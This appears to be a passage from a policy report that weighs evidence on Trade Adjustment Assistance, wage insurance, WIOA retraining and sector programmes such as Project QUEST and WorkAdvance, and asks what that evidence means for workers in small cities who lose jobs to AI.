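D'Amico and Schochet estimated the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, half of which fell on the participants themselves, mostly through lower earnings. To break even, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the full comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. These estimates leave out any benefit from making trade deals easier to pass. D'Amico and Schochet thought that even a modest contribution to passing trade deals would outweigh the costs, but that benefit is not relevant to judging a scheme for workers displaced by AI.

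### The investigators who said yes more often

Hyman avoided the matching problem by using the way the Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators. Supervisors assigned cases mainly by workload and industry experience, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Two similar groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting TAA, depending on which investigator was available.

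For each petition, he calculated the share of the investigator's other cases that had ended in approval. He then compared workers whose petitions went to lenient and strict investigators, allowing for industry and for each investigator's experience. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$\text{effect of approval} = \frac{Y_L - Y_S}{A_L - A_S}$

where $Y$ is workers' average later earnings, $A$ is the share approved, and $L$ and $S$ stand for lenient and strict investigators. Suppose lenient investigators approve 30 percentage points more petitions, and their workers later earn $3,000 a year more on average. The investigator can affect earnings only through the decision, so approval must be worth $10,000 a year to the workers whose outcome depended on who got the file.

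Hyman used Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 workers from 4,700 plants in 24 states and Washington, D.C., between 1990 and 2011. Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin were missing. Hyman matched plants by name and address and kept only clear matches, so the sample mostly represents stand-alone factories in rural areas. That makes it more relevant to small cities than most national studies of retraining.

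Workers who received TAA gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, then overtook similar workers who did not receive it. After ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total, two-thirds of it from working more and one-third from higher pay. On average, their advantage in annual earnings had shrunk to nothing by the tenth year. It lasted only in states where training tended to be longer. Hyman concluded that the skills from shorter courses had gone out of date, although states that pay for longer courses may differ in other ways.

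Hyman's evidence that TAA helped is much better than his evidence of how much it helped. The size of the gain is hard to accept. It is an average for everyone whose petition succeeded, including those who never used the benefits, and D'Amico and Schochet found no effect on the earnings of eligible non-participants over two years. If only half of the approved workers took part, as in their study, participants must have gained about $100,000 each, nearly four years' pay for people who had earned about $27,000 a year. Hyman's separate estimate for the years after training, about $10,000 a year per approved worker, implies an even larger gain.

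Despite these large gains, TAA may not have been good value. Hyman compared the gains with the cost of training, income support and lost work, and estimated a return to society of between 0 and 9.1 per cent a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund the programme harm the rest of the economy. The extra tax that participants paid did not cover the programme's cost.

### Why the two studies disagree

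Hyman's longer follow-up explains only part of the difference, because his workers were already ahead soon after training ended, within the four years that Schochet and colleagues covered. The recession probably matters more, since Hyman's petitions span two decades and the Mathematica sample comes from a single, unusually unlucky year.

Selection probably matters too. In Hyman's ordinary statistical comparison of approved and rejected workers, approved workers earned $964 a year less after training. The difference became positive only when he used the variation between investigators. The firms that lost most to imports were the most likely to win approval, so approved workers may have had worse prospects in ways the records didn't show. The Mathematica comparison could have had a similar problem despite its careful matching.

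The two studies also measured effects on different people. Hyman's estimate applies to workers whose petitions one investigator would approve and another would reject. Workers whose whole industry had clearly moved to Asia could have gained less, although he found no significant difference between industries with high and low exposure to trade.

The most important result for small cities is that the gains were nearly twice as large for workers from counties with above-median unemployment. Janesville's shortage of vacancies would suggest smaller gains in such places, but workers may have gained more by leaving. In these counties, TAA made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market, from a baseline of 26 per cent, and 28 points more likely to change industry. Most of the earnings gains seem to have gone to those who moved, though they may have had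 better prospects anyway.

If Hyman is right, TAA helped laid-off workers partly by helping them leave. Their departure eases competition for the remaining jobs, but the city loses residents, customers and taxpayers, so even an excellent retraining program could shrink the city that funds it. Schochet and colleagues, however, found very little effect on moving. Hyman's data also lack 26 states, so workers who moved there can't be tracked, and the size of any outflow is uncertain.

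### Wage insurance and the age-50 rule

Wage insurance was open only to workers who were at least 50 when they started a new job. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Workers aged 49 and 50 from the same factory are much alike, and both could get TAA's training and income support, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 should come from wage insurance. The study followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms, according to the blog post *Paper Explores Whether Wage Insurance Buffers Impact Of Disruption*.

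Eligibility raised the employment rate by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years after the layoff. The effect had faded after four years, when most people in both groups who wanted work had presumably found it. In those four years, eligible workers earned a total of over $18,000 (about 26 per cent) more, mainly because they went back to work sooner.

The higher total earnings suggest that wage insurance did not usually have the effect its critics fear, which is to push people into bad jobs and leave them there when the subsidy ends. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) explain in *Wage Insurance*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that the government also gained financially, because workers claimed fewer other benefits and paid more tax. The retraining, by contrast, cost more than it raised in extra tax, even on Hyman's favourable estimates.

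The result may not hold for a 30-year-old, who has more working years to benefit from a new skill, or for a 63-year-old close to retirement. The design also can't detect displacement. After a plant closure in a small city, some 50-year-olds may be taking jobs that 49-year-olds would have had, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

Wage insurance also helps only workers who can find a new job. It can help a clerk accept a lower-paid post at the hospital, but not if the hospital has 13,000 applicants. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia's records, suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance looks better for older workers where jobs are available, because it is cheaper and faster.

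### The programme since 2022

TAA for workers began phasing out on July 1, 2022, under an expiry date Congress set in 2015 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Labor Department can no longer certify petitions, though workers already covered can still use their benefits. The programme had 6,886 participants in fiscal year 2023 (*TAA Termination Impacts*, 2024), whereas it used to certify more than 100,000 workers a year. The department has asked for $28.8 million for the programme for 2027, down from $50.3 million in 2026.

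Democrats have tried to revive Trade Adjustment Assistance in both houses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), introduced in March, would restore the rules in force until June 2021 and let a single worker file a petition. The bill had 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

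Opponents of TAA see no reason to bring it back. Muhlhausen, in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that TAA gave excessive benefits to a small fraction of laid-off workers and that three evaluations had found no gain in their wages. Hyman's study weakens the claim about wages but not the one about benefits. Equitable Growth, a research group that favours more help for displaced workers, agrees in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) that the programme missed many of the people it was meant for, but concludes that a successor should act faster, last longer and give workers more choice.

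### Extending such aid to workers displaced by AI

No bill has yet produced a working TAA program for AI. The closest is the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would order a study of how to design a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program". It would also require employers to state in their legally required mass-layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor, and to estimate its share of the job losses, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a Republican discussion draft from June, also includes changes to layoff notices and a study of AI adjustment assistance.

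Other proposals would provide money sooner:

- A Democratic bill from December 2025 would authorise up to $90 million in grants in one year for the workers most affected by AI, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025).
- Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), would set up a national board to support training.
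- Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net.
- Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, from October 2026, would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and extend them to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 per cent.

Supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's bill argue that the companies that profit from AI owe something to the people it displaces. In Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Jason Goldman, a former White House technology official, says that internet policy came years after the damage and that Congress should act earlier this time. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that Wyden makes a similar case for repairing unemployment insurance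 before the next crisis. AI has not caused widespread unemployment so far, so Congress would be spending on a problem of unknown size.

Any scheme that copies TAA's eligibility test has to determine whether AI caused a layoff. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, questions whether anyone can do that reliably. TAA's record is discouraging. Its investigators could subpoena company accounts and look for falling sales or a new factory in Mexico, but a worker's chances of approval still depended on which investigator handled the case, a variation that Hyman's study relied on.

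Job losses caused by AI leave less evidence than those caused by imports. An insurer might introduce a claims-processing model, lose a large customer and cut 300 clerks in the same quarter. Its managers may not know how many of the jobs would have survived without the model. They also have reasons to misstate the cause. Investors may respond better to news of AI than to news of weak sales, while a firm that expects AI layoffs to bring a tax or bad publicity would rather blame the economy. If the insurer stops hiring school leavers instead, there is no layoff to investigate.

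*A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, recommends the alternative, which is to help people whatever the cause of their job loss. That would end the unequal treatment of the two furniture factories and spare laid-off workers a wait for a ruling from Washington. It would also cost more, because it covers many people who would soon find work without extra help. Wyden's bill limits that cost by tying the longest benefits to high unemployment. But if the trigger is a state or national rate, a closure that leaves one small city with 12 per cent unemployment won't extend anybody's benefits.

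## The US public training system and workers exposed to AI

With TAA closed to new cases, Americans who lose a job to AI have to rely on the general system for jobseekers. Its main law is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014, which funds job-search help and some retraining, regardless of why people lost their jobs. About 95 per cent of the people who use it get no retraining.

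Randomised trials of American training programmes have found small gains on average. For workers in occupations that AI or other automation could affect, the most direct evidence comes from two studies of WIOA records. One found that retraining raised the earnings of AI-exposed workers by about $3,000 a quarter in recent years. The other found that participants rarely moved into work harder to automate. Their findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because most people in the second study didn't retrain.

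### What a jobseeker gets and who decides

A jobseeker starts at a public job centre, like the one Bob Borremans ran in Janesville. Anyone can get help there with finding vacancies, applying for them and choosing a career. To get training, jobseekers have to persuade a caseworker that they need it to get a decently paid job and that they can finish it. Most people who get approval receive a voucher and choose a course from the state's list.

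The money comes mainly from two streams. The Adult stream gives priority to people on low incomes or public benefits, and the Dislocated Worker stream is for people who have been laid off or are about to be. Between 2017 and 2023, the Adult stream paid for 53 per cent of the training and the Dislocated Worker stream for 23 per cent, according to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026). A local workforce board, most of whose members must come from business, decides how to spend the area's share.

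WIOA sets no standard course length, and boards can cap a course's length and price. A voucher may pay for a short course in spreadsheets or part of a nursing degree. Boards may also help with childcare or travel, but WIOA has no equivalent of TAA's long income support. A laid-off clerk therefore usually needs a course that ends before unemployment benefits or savings run out.

Jacobs and Canedy cite estimates that about 200,000 people a year get training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million. That is $2,500 each, a third of what TAA typically spent on a course. Trainees have to choose among more than 75,000 programmes without comparable figures on how earlier students fared. About 40 per cent go into low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant, which have plenty of vacancies but rarely lead to promotion.

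Since July 1, 2026, Pell grants, the main federal grants for students from low-income families, have also covered courses of 8 to 15 weeks, under a law that Congress passed in 2025. They previously excluded most courses shorter than 15 weeks. The state's governor must approve each course, at least 70 per cent of its students must finish it, and at least 70 per cent of those who finish must find work.

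The job-placement rule protects students from courses that don't lead to jobs, but it could hurt a small city after a big layoff. A good welding course might lose its funding because nobody nearby is hiring welders, just when more people want to enrol. Pell grants also depend on family income, so a laid-off secretary whose spouse has a steady job may get nothing.

### What 56 randomised studies found

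*An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*, from August 2026, is the most recent broad review of whether retraining courses work. David Roodman, an independent researcher, wrote it with Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They averaged the results of 56 randomised American studies in a meta-analysis and also looked at experiments in Europe.

The review included only stand-alone training programmes, according to Work Shift, a newsletter about education and employment. That excluded apprenticeships, vocational courses in high schools and community colleges such as Blackhawk. The programmes lasted six months on average and trained people for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician and welder. Most trainees were young or had low incomes, and probably few resembled a 50-year-old insurance clerk with a mortgage.

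Among people offered a training place, employment rose by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, according to Anthropic's summary. The cost was about $13,000 per person, and the government recovered more than half of it through extra tax and lower benefit payments. A few sector programmes produced gains several times larger, though attempts to copy them have often failed. Job Corps, a large federal programme for disadvantaged young people, had essentially no effect.

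Work Shift reported slightly smaller average gains of about 2 points in employment and $800 a year in earnings. The length of the follow-up may explain the difference. *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an article on the AI-written news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that programmes consisting mainly of training raised employment by 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in years three to five. Rounded, these figures match the "two to three" points in Anthropic's summary, and the earnings gain may also have shrunk over time. The two averages may also cover different programmes.

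The difference affects whether the training is worth its cost. Anthropic describes the programmes as roughly breaking even once all the benefits are counted. But at $1,000 a year, the extra earnings take 13 years to add up to $13,000, and at $800 they take more than 16. If the gains are shrinking by the fifth year, the extra earnings from a typical programme may never reach that total.

People who lose the lottery in such trials can often enrol in another course, so the trials tend to understate the effect of training compared with no training. But for a city deciding whether to fund another programme, what people would have done anyway is the right comparison.

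Anthropic has an interest in the subject because its products could displace the workers who would need retraining. Its *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) states that the company is trying to prevent or minimise job losses. Anthropic has also committed an initial $150 million to a scheme run by CodePath, a training provider, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*. An AI company that wanted to calm fears about job losses would presumably prefer evidence that retraining works well. Roodman and Massenkoff instead doubted that existing programmes could handle a large shock, which makes their main finding more credible. Their recommendation to expand promising programmes is more in line with the company's own plans. Anthropic's model also extracted the data from the studies, so it would be useful to have that step checked independently.

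### What 1,000 training offers would achieve

Suppose a government offers training to 1,000 people at $13,000 each. The two sets of published averages give the following results.

| | Lower figures | Higher figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people in work | 20 | 30 |
| Total cost | $13 million | $13 million |
| Cost per extra person in work | $650,000 | $433,000 |
| Extra earnings a year, all 1,000 people | $800,000 | $1 million |

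The high cost per extra person in work overstates how wasteful the training is. If each of the 20 extra workers earned $25,000 a year, they would account for $500,000 of the $800,000 in extra earnings. The other $300,000 would be higher pay for people who would have had a job anyway. The government also recovers at least half its money, which brings the net cost per extra person in work below $325,000 on the lower figures and below $217,000 on the higher ones. If the 20 people stay in work for ten years, the full cost is $65,000 for each extra year of employment.

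The calculation applies the $13,000 to everyone who gets an offer, but Work Shift describes it as the cost per participant. If only 750 of the 1,000 took up their places, the total would be $9.75 million, and each extra person in work would cost between $325,000 and $488,000 before any savings to the government.

If 5,000 workers lost their jobs in a city of 150,000 people with a workforce of 75,000, the unemployment rate could rise by nearly seven percentage points. Training all of them would cost $65 million and put an extra 100 to 150 in work, lowering the rate by at most 0.2 points. Work Shift quotes Roodman and Massenkoff's conclusion that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

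Even this small reduction may be an overestimate, because some of the extra people in work may have taken jobs from their neighbours, as happened in the French job-search experiment. But the averages come from short courses for people who were mostly early in their careers or had earned little. Experienced workers with savings might do better, although Roodman and Massenkoff warned that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to recover their old incomes.

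### Trainees who came from AI-exposed work

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied people whose old occupations were exposed to AI. They used WIOA records, which show people's occupations before and after training and the occupation they trained for. Benjamin Hyman also carried out the study of TAA investigators.

The economists classified occupations using 2017 scores of how suitable each occupation's tasks were for machine learning, and counted workers from occupations above the median as highly exposed. Karen Ni, one of the economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common of these occupations included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, while the least exposed trainees tended to be movers, packagers and industrial truck drivers. The highly exposed group was therefore much closer to the clerks Manning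 and Aguirre were worried about than to software developers.

The economists matched each trainee with a similar person who had also gone to a job centre but received only job-search help. Each match came from an occupation with similar AI exposure in the same year. This deals with a common problem in studies of training. People often enrol just after their earnings have dropped, and some would have recovered without a course, so a simple comparison of earnings before and after would credit the course with that recovery.

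The first version of the paper, from August 2025, covered about 1.67 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023. Training raised earnings for workers from AI-exposed occupations by about $1,470 a quarter, in 2010 dollars, about 25 per cent less than for other trainees. Those who trained for another AI-exposed occupation gained about $1,040, 29 per cent less than exposed workers who trained for something more general.

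Hyman and colleagues later added data for 2024, which brought the total to 1.9 million periods of training. In the latest version, the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. They also found many occupations from which workers could move into more exposed work and earn more; the first version put these at 25 to 40 per cent of all occupations.

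A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, twelve times the average in the randomised trials. Part of the gap could reflect a real difference in how much the training raised earnings. Labour was scarce after the pandemic, and Hyman and colleagues suggested in the first version of their paper that a certificate is worth more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally reject. The trial averages also include people who were offered training but never started it.

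But some of the gap is probably due to selection. Caseworkers can steer people towards training if they think they will succeed, and motivated people are more likely to ask for it. The first version matches people on personal characteristics and earnings from only three earlier quarters. Many local boards don't record occupations, and after dropping incomplete records the economists had about 108,000 matched cases, or 6 to 7 per cent of the total. They found that people with and without occupation codes looked similar at the start. Still, a trainee who never found another job has no later occupation to record, so the sample probably contains too many successes.

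Studies without random assignment can be reliable if the data are good enough. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) used tax records for all American adults to predict what trainees would have earned without training. Their estimates closely matched the results of 37 randomised trials. But the tax records cover much longer work histories than the WIOA records, so this doesn't show that matching on three calendar quarters of earnings would be as accurate.

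It is also unclear how much the recent gains have to do with AI. In the earlier years, the exposure scores mostly identified routine office work that ordinary software could already do. Some people who retrained in 2022 left exposed occupations when hospitals and trucking companies were badly short of staff. If AI eliminated office jobs during a slump, clerks who took the same courses could gain much less.

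### Why participants rarely left automatable work

Julian Jacobs (Oxford and Google DeepMind) and Jordan Canedy (Forecasting Research Institute) examined about 23 million completed periods of WIOA participation to see whether the program moved people out of work that machines could do. Most of these periods involved only job-search help or career advice. Where the records were good enough to tell, 45 per cent of participants returned to their old industry and 27 per cent to the same occupation.

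To measure success, they built an index from the change in a participant's earnings and in how routine the work was:

$I = 0.5\,W + 0.25\,C + 0.25\,M$

Here $W$ is the change in earnings after inflation, $C$ is the reduction in routine mental tasks such as processing forms, and $M$ is the reduction in routine manual tasks. Each ranges from −1 to 1. A cashier who returns to the same occupation on better pay, with $W = 0.2$, scores 0.1, which counts as a success even though the new job is no harder to automate than the old one.

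The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. Of the people who retrained, 61 per cent had a positive score, compared with 58 per cent of those who didn't. Most of the positive scores came from higher pay. Trainees had been earning about half as much as other participants before they came to the job centre, so they had more room to improve, and many might have seen their pay recover without a course.

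Jacobs and Canedy probably understate how much the trainees changed occupation. After training, 39 per cent did fewer routine mental tasks and 29 per cent did fewer routine manual ones, compared with about 22 per cent of people who did not retrain. The share for mental tasks is about three-quarters higher than among people who did not retrain, though Jacobs and Canedy call the increase slight. Lorry driving became the most common occupation, with 16 per cent of trainees, and more people worked in hospitals and clinics. The share in customer service fell only from 4.2 to 3.2 per cent.

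Apprenticeships and courses designed for a particular employer had some of the best results, with 71 per cent of participants scoring above zero. But employers choose their apprentices, so this is weaker evidence for employer-led training than it seems. Short job-readiness courses, which cover things like interviews and punctuality, did slightly better, at 73 per cent, though few people would expect them to prepare a worker for a new occupation.

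The index also leaves out most participants. It requires data on each person's occupation and earnings before and after the programme, which Jacobs and Canedy had for fewer than 1 per cent of people who didn't retrain and about 8 per cent of those who did. It excludes people who never found another job, so the true success rate is almost certainly lower.

### How both results can be true

The two studies use records from the same system to answer different questions.

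| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Trainees | All participants, of whom under 5 per cent trained |
| Comparison | Similar people who got only job-search help | The same people before and after |
| Measure of technology | Tasks that AI could do | Routine tasks |
| Main outcome | Earnings | An index of earnings and routine tasks |

The most important difference between the studies is who was studied. If 5 per cent of participants retrain, the average for all participants barely changes, even if many of those trainees change occupation. WIOA could therefore help its trainees while doing very little to move the workforce away from automatable jobs.

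The choice of comparison also affects the result. Suppose two clerks each earn $7,000 a quarter. One retrains and later earns $7,500, while the other gets only job-search help and later earns $5,500. Hyman's method compares the two clerks and gives a gain of $2,000, while a before-and-after comparison of the trainee's earnings gives $500. This may be why the two studies show opposite trends in recent years. Hyman and his colleagues found much larger gains from training in 2022–2024, while the share of participants with a positive score on the other index fell from 65 per cent in the 2020 programme year to 48 per cent in 2023. Training can be worth more when most participants are doing worse, because it spares people some of the loss.

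Finally, work can be routine without being exposed to AI, or exposed without being routine. A clerk who becomes a lorry driver leaves office work that AI could do, but driving involves repetitive manual tasks, so the index may show little improvement. A cashier who becomes a junior analyst does less routine work but may be more exposed to AI. Jacobs and Canedy chose routine tasks because AI had displaced few workers by 2023 and they wanted to know how well WIOA had handled earlier automation. For a clerk deciding what to study now, exposure to AI is probably more relevant, though neither measure predicts whether the new occupation will still be hiring in ten years.

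### Differences between local economies

Participants improved more often in poorer states. Of those with full records, 67 per cent had a positive score in Alabama and 65 per cent in Arkansas, compared with 46 per cent in New York and 47 per cent in Massachusetts. The gap may reflect differences in wages rather than in the quality of training. Where wages are low, an entry-level job may pay more than a participant earned before, while someone laid off from a well-paid job in Boston needs a higher wage to match their previous earnings.

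Within states, the local workforce board was one of the best predictors of success, behind only the participant's previous occupation and industry. Once the model included the board, the local unemployment rate, average income and population added little. Jacobs and Canedy suggest that the quality of a board's management and its contacts with employers may matter, but differences between boards also reflect any other differences between their areas. When they used only regional economic data, population density and the unemployment rate were the best predictors. They take this as a sign that people do better where there are more alternative jobs, although a ranking of predictors can't show how much difference density makes.

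Chetty and colleagues found that the same training programme had very different effects on earnings in different places and years. A small city that adopts a course with good results elsewhere therefore can't count on the same gains. The evidence is mixed on whether training helps more where local employers are hiring. Training under WIOA helped workers most in years when labour was scarce nationally, whereas TAA helped them most in counties with high unemployment.

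The difference may come from what the programmes let people do. TAA could support someone through two years of study, and workers from weak local economies often moved away afterwards. A WIOA trainee with a $2,500 voucher and a few months of savings is more likely to need a job soon and close to home.

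## Project QUEST and other sector programmes

Sector programmes are the main exception to the small average gains that Roodman and Massenkoff found for American training. In randomised trials, the best of them raised earnings by thousands of dollars a year, in some cases for a decade. But most similar programmes have not raised earnings, including one in south Texas modelled on the programme with the longest record of gains. Every clear success so far has been in a large city.

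### How Project QUEST works

Levi Strauss closed its San Antonio clothing factory in 1990, and 1,100 people lost their jobs. The city's hotels and restaurants were hiring, but mostly for low pay. Two community groups met local business leaders and learned that health-care employers had well-paid jobs they couldn't fill, and that some were recruiting abroad. The groups got employers to commit to hiring residents once they had trained, pressed the mayor into providing $2 million, and founded Project QUEST in 1992, according to Elliott and Roder's *Escalating Gains* (2017).

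The typical participant in QUEST's trial was a Latina mother of about 30 with a high-school diploma, who had earned about $11,000 in the past year from irregular work. QUEST began by screening applicants. Its founders wanted people with a high-school qualification and at least 20 working years ahead of them. Recruiters warned applicants how hard the programme would be and asked what support they had at home. Participants whose reading or maths was too weak for the college placement test took remedial classes first.

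She then enrols full-time at a community college to train as a nurse, a medical records coder, or a surgical, ultrasound or radiology technician. QUEST pays for tuition, books, transport, uniforms, tutoring and the licensing exam. She attends a weekly meeting on topics such as study skills and time management, and she must hand in attendance sheets signed by her instructors or lose the support. A counsellor helps her with personal and academic problems, whereas few of the laid-off students at Blackhawk got one-on-one counselling. Once she qualifies, QUEST helps with her CV and interviews and refers her to employers that are hiring.

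Participants use these services for 23 months on average, according to Social Programs That Work's *Project QUEST*, a summary from Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded some of the research. QUEST does not pay for rent or food, but refers people to other agencies for help with them. TAA paid people an income while they trained. Without that income, a laid-off clerk with a mortgage might not manage two years of full-time study.

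### What the QUEST trial found

Between 2006 and 2008, a lottery gave 207 of 410 applicants a place in QUEST. The other 203 could look for training elsewhere. Elliott and Roder surveyed 84 per cent of the applicants six years later. The figures for years 9 and 11 come from state wage records, in 2019 dollars, as reported in Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Project QUEST* (2022).

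| Year after the lottery | QUEST group's average earnings | Control group's average earnings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,177 | $11,895 | −$1,718 |
| 2 | $13,557 | $14,660 | −$1,103 |
| 3 | $18,194 | $15,908 | +$2,286 |
| 4 | $21,877 | $18,851 | +$3,025 |
| 5 | $24,818 | $20,773 | +$4,045 |
| 6 | $28,204 | $23,124 | +$5,080 |
| 9 | $34,934 | $29,208 | +$5,726 |
| 11 | $35,500 | $30,884 | +$4,616 |

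As with college in Washington State and Ohio, participants earned less at first, while they were studying, and more later. Until about year five, the differences could be due to chance. The later gain lasted, averaging about $6,000 a year in 2022 dollars from year 9 to year 14, although the estimates for the last two years are too imprecise to rule out no gain.

Most of the early gain came from better jobs. In each of the first six years, about the same share of both groups worked at some point. From the fourth year, QUEST participants were more likely to work all twelve months. In the sixth, those with jobs earned $17.26 an hour, compared with $15.34 in the control group. By year 11, 84 per cent of the QUEST group had some work, compared with 74 per cent of the control group.

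QUEST cost $10,501 per participant. Based on the first six rows of the table, the average participant's extra earnings totalled about $6,500 after five years and $11,600 after six, so they first exceeded the cost in year six. In the 14-year study, the cost was $16,244 in 2022 dollars and the return was 234 per cent, according to the San Antonio Report, a local news site.

In the control group, 77 per cent also took classes or training, so the comparison is not between college and no college. QUEST steered people towards a particular qualification and helped them finish it. Within six years, 62 per cent of the QUEST group had the health-care certificate they had aimed for, compared with 26 per cent of the control group.

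People aged 25 or over gained more than younger ones, which is encouraging for displaced workers. But only a quarter of the sample was 35 or older, nine in ten were women, and only 42 per cent had worked every month of the previous year. CLEAR, the US Labor Department's evidence service, rates the trial highly in its review, *Eleven Year Gains*, but warns that the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the greater chance that some would look significant by luck.

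### Per Scholas and Year Up

Two other programmes have comparable evidence, and both are shorter than QUEST. Per Scholas, in the Bronx, trains unemployed and low-paid adults for 15 weeks to repair computers and run networks. *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, from Social Programs That Work, covers its two trials. Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 five months of classes followed by a six-month internship, mostly in IT or finance. Social Programs That Work also summarises Year Up's trial at eight urban sites.

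| | Project QUEST | Per Scholas | Year Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in trials | 410 | 443 and 700 | 2,544 |
| Length | About two years | 15 weeks | One year |
| Industry | Health care | IT | IT and finance |
| Annual gain | $5,080 in year six | $5,466 in year eight | $8,251 in year seven |

Per Scholas costs about $8,000 per participant in 2025 dollars. In its second trial, the people it trained earned about $42,000 more than the control group over ten years. The gain shrank to roughly $2,000 a year in years nine and ten and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The decline may be real, perhaps because the control group caught up, or it may be noise, since earnings vary more between people as they age, which makes small differences harder to detect.

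Year Up has the largest effect but is the least relevant to displaced workers. A 20-year-old with little work history gives up much less by spending a year in training than a 50-year-old does, and an employer may see a 50-year-old intern quite differently from a younger one.

### WorkAdvance, from the Bronx to Tulsa

WorkAdvance tested whether other organisations could get such results. Four providers followed the same model: intensive screening, preparation for work, training for a credential, placement, and continued coaching to help people keep their jobs and move up. One of the four was Per Scholas, which was being tested for the second time. Between 2011 and 2013, 2,564 people entered the lotteries. The programme cost between $5,200 and $6,700 per participant, according to MDRC (2016), the research organisation that helped design the model and ran the trial.

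After two years, earnings had risen significantly at three of the four WorkAdvance sites, as the New York City Center for Economic Opportunity (2016) reported. The average gain was 14 per cent, ranging from nothing at one site to 26 per cent at another, according to MDRC's *New Findings Show That WorkAdvance Sectoral Training and Advancement Program Boosts Earnings*.

By year seven, the sites' results had diverged further. The figures below are from *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* (Kanengiser and Schaberg, 2022).

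| Site and industry | Average earnings with WorkAdvance | Control group | Difference | Earned $40,000 or more (with WorkAdvance / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx: IT | $40,494 | $35,651 | +$4,844 | 48.8% / 42.4% |
| Brooklyn: environmental clean-up | $28,045 | $25,511 | +$2,534 | 32.8% / 25.2% |
| Tulsa: transport, manufacturing | $20,081 | $19,729 | +$353 | 16.9% / 15.5% |
| Northeast Ohio: health care, manufacturing | $20,569 | $19,683 | +$886 | 17.1% / 12.7% |

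Only the Bronx gain in average earnings is statistically significant. The share earning $40,000 or more rose at every site except Tulsa, but these increases are significant only by a lenient standard. No site raised employment.

Tulsa and northeast Ohio are the closest of the four to a small-city economy, although metropolitan Tulsa has about a million people and metropolitan Cleveland about two million. The provider in Tulsa, Madison Strategies Group, was new to the city and needed time to find colleges and employers to work with. It started with transport, then added manufacturing when it realised that people trained to make aircraft or vehicle parts could work in other factories too. At first it sent some participants straight into jobs without training, but they ended up in low-paid work, so it largely dropped that option. Participants were ahead of the control group in the second and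 third years, but the advantage had faded by year seven. The provider later kept only two of the classes from the trial, having learned that many of the others didn't fit the jobs available in Tulsa.

In northeast Ohio, Towards Employment knew health care but had to build its contacts in manufacturing from scratch. It relied on colleges, trade bodies and other charities to deliver parts of the programme. A small city would probably have to do the same. Per Scholas lists the Ohio locations as Cleveland and Youngstown, but Kanengiser and Schaberg note that the analysis left out a second location. If that was Youngstown, the smallest place in the study is missing from the results.

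These trials leave open whether sector programmes can work outside New York. The published figures imply margins of error that run from a loss of about $2,500 a year to a gain of about $3,200 in Tulsa, and from a loss of $1,700 to a gain of $3,500 in Ohio. Both ranges include a gain of $3,000, which would be about 15 per cent of earnings, similar to the gain in the Bronx. The participants also differed. In Tulsa, 40 per cent had a criminal conviction, compared with 10 per cent in the Bronx, and 10 per cent had a degree or other college qualification, compared with 30 per cent in the Bronx. Nobody can therefore separate the effect of the city from the effect of who enrolled.

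### What produces the gains

Screening alone can't explain the difference between the two groups, because everyone in both groups passed it before the lottery. But it may affect whether the training helps. Per Scholas looks for applicants who can finish the course and succeed in IT but aren't qualified enough to find a job easily without it. Across the four WorkAdvance sites, people who had been out of work for one to six months gained about $3,200 a year in year seven, while those who had a job or had lost one within the past month had no measurable gain. This gap could be due to chance. If it is real, a clerk who applies the week after a layoff may benefit less from the programme than one who has been looking for work for three months.

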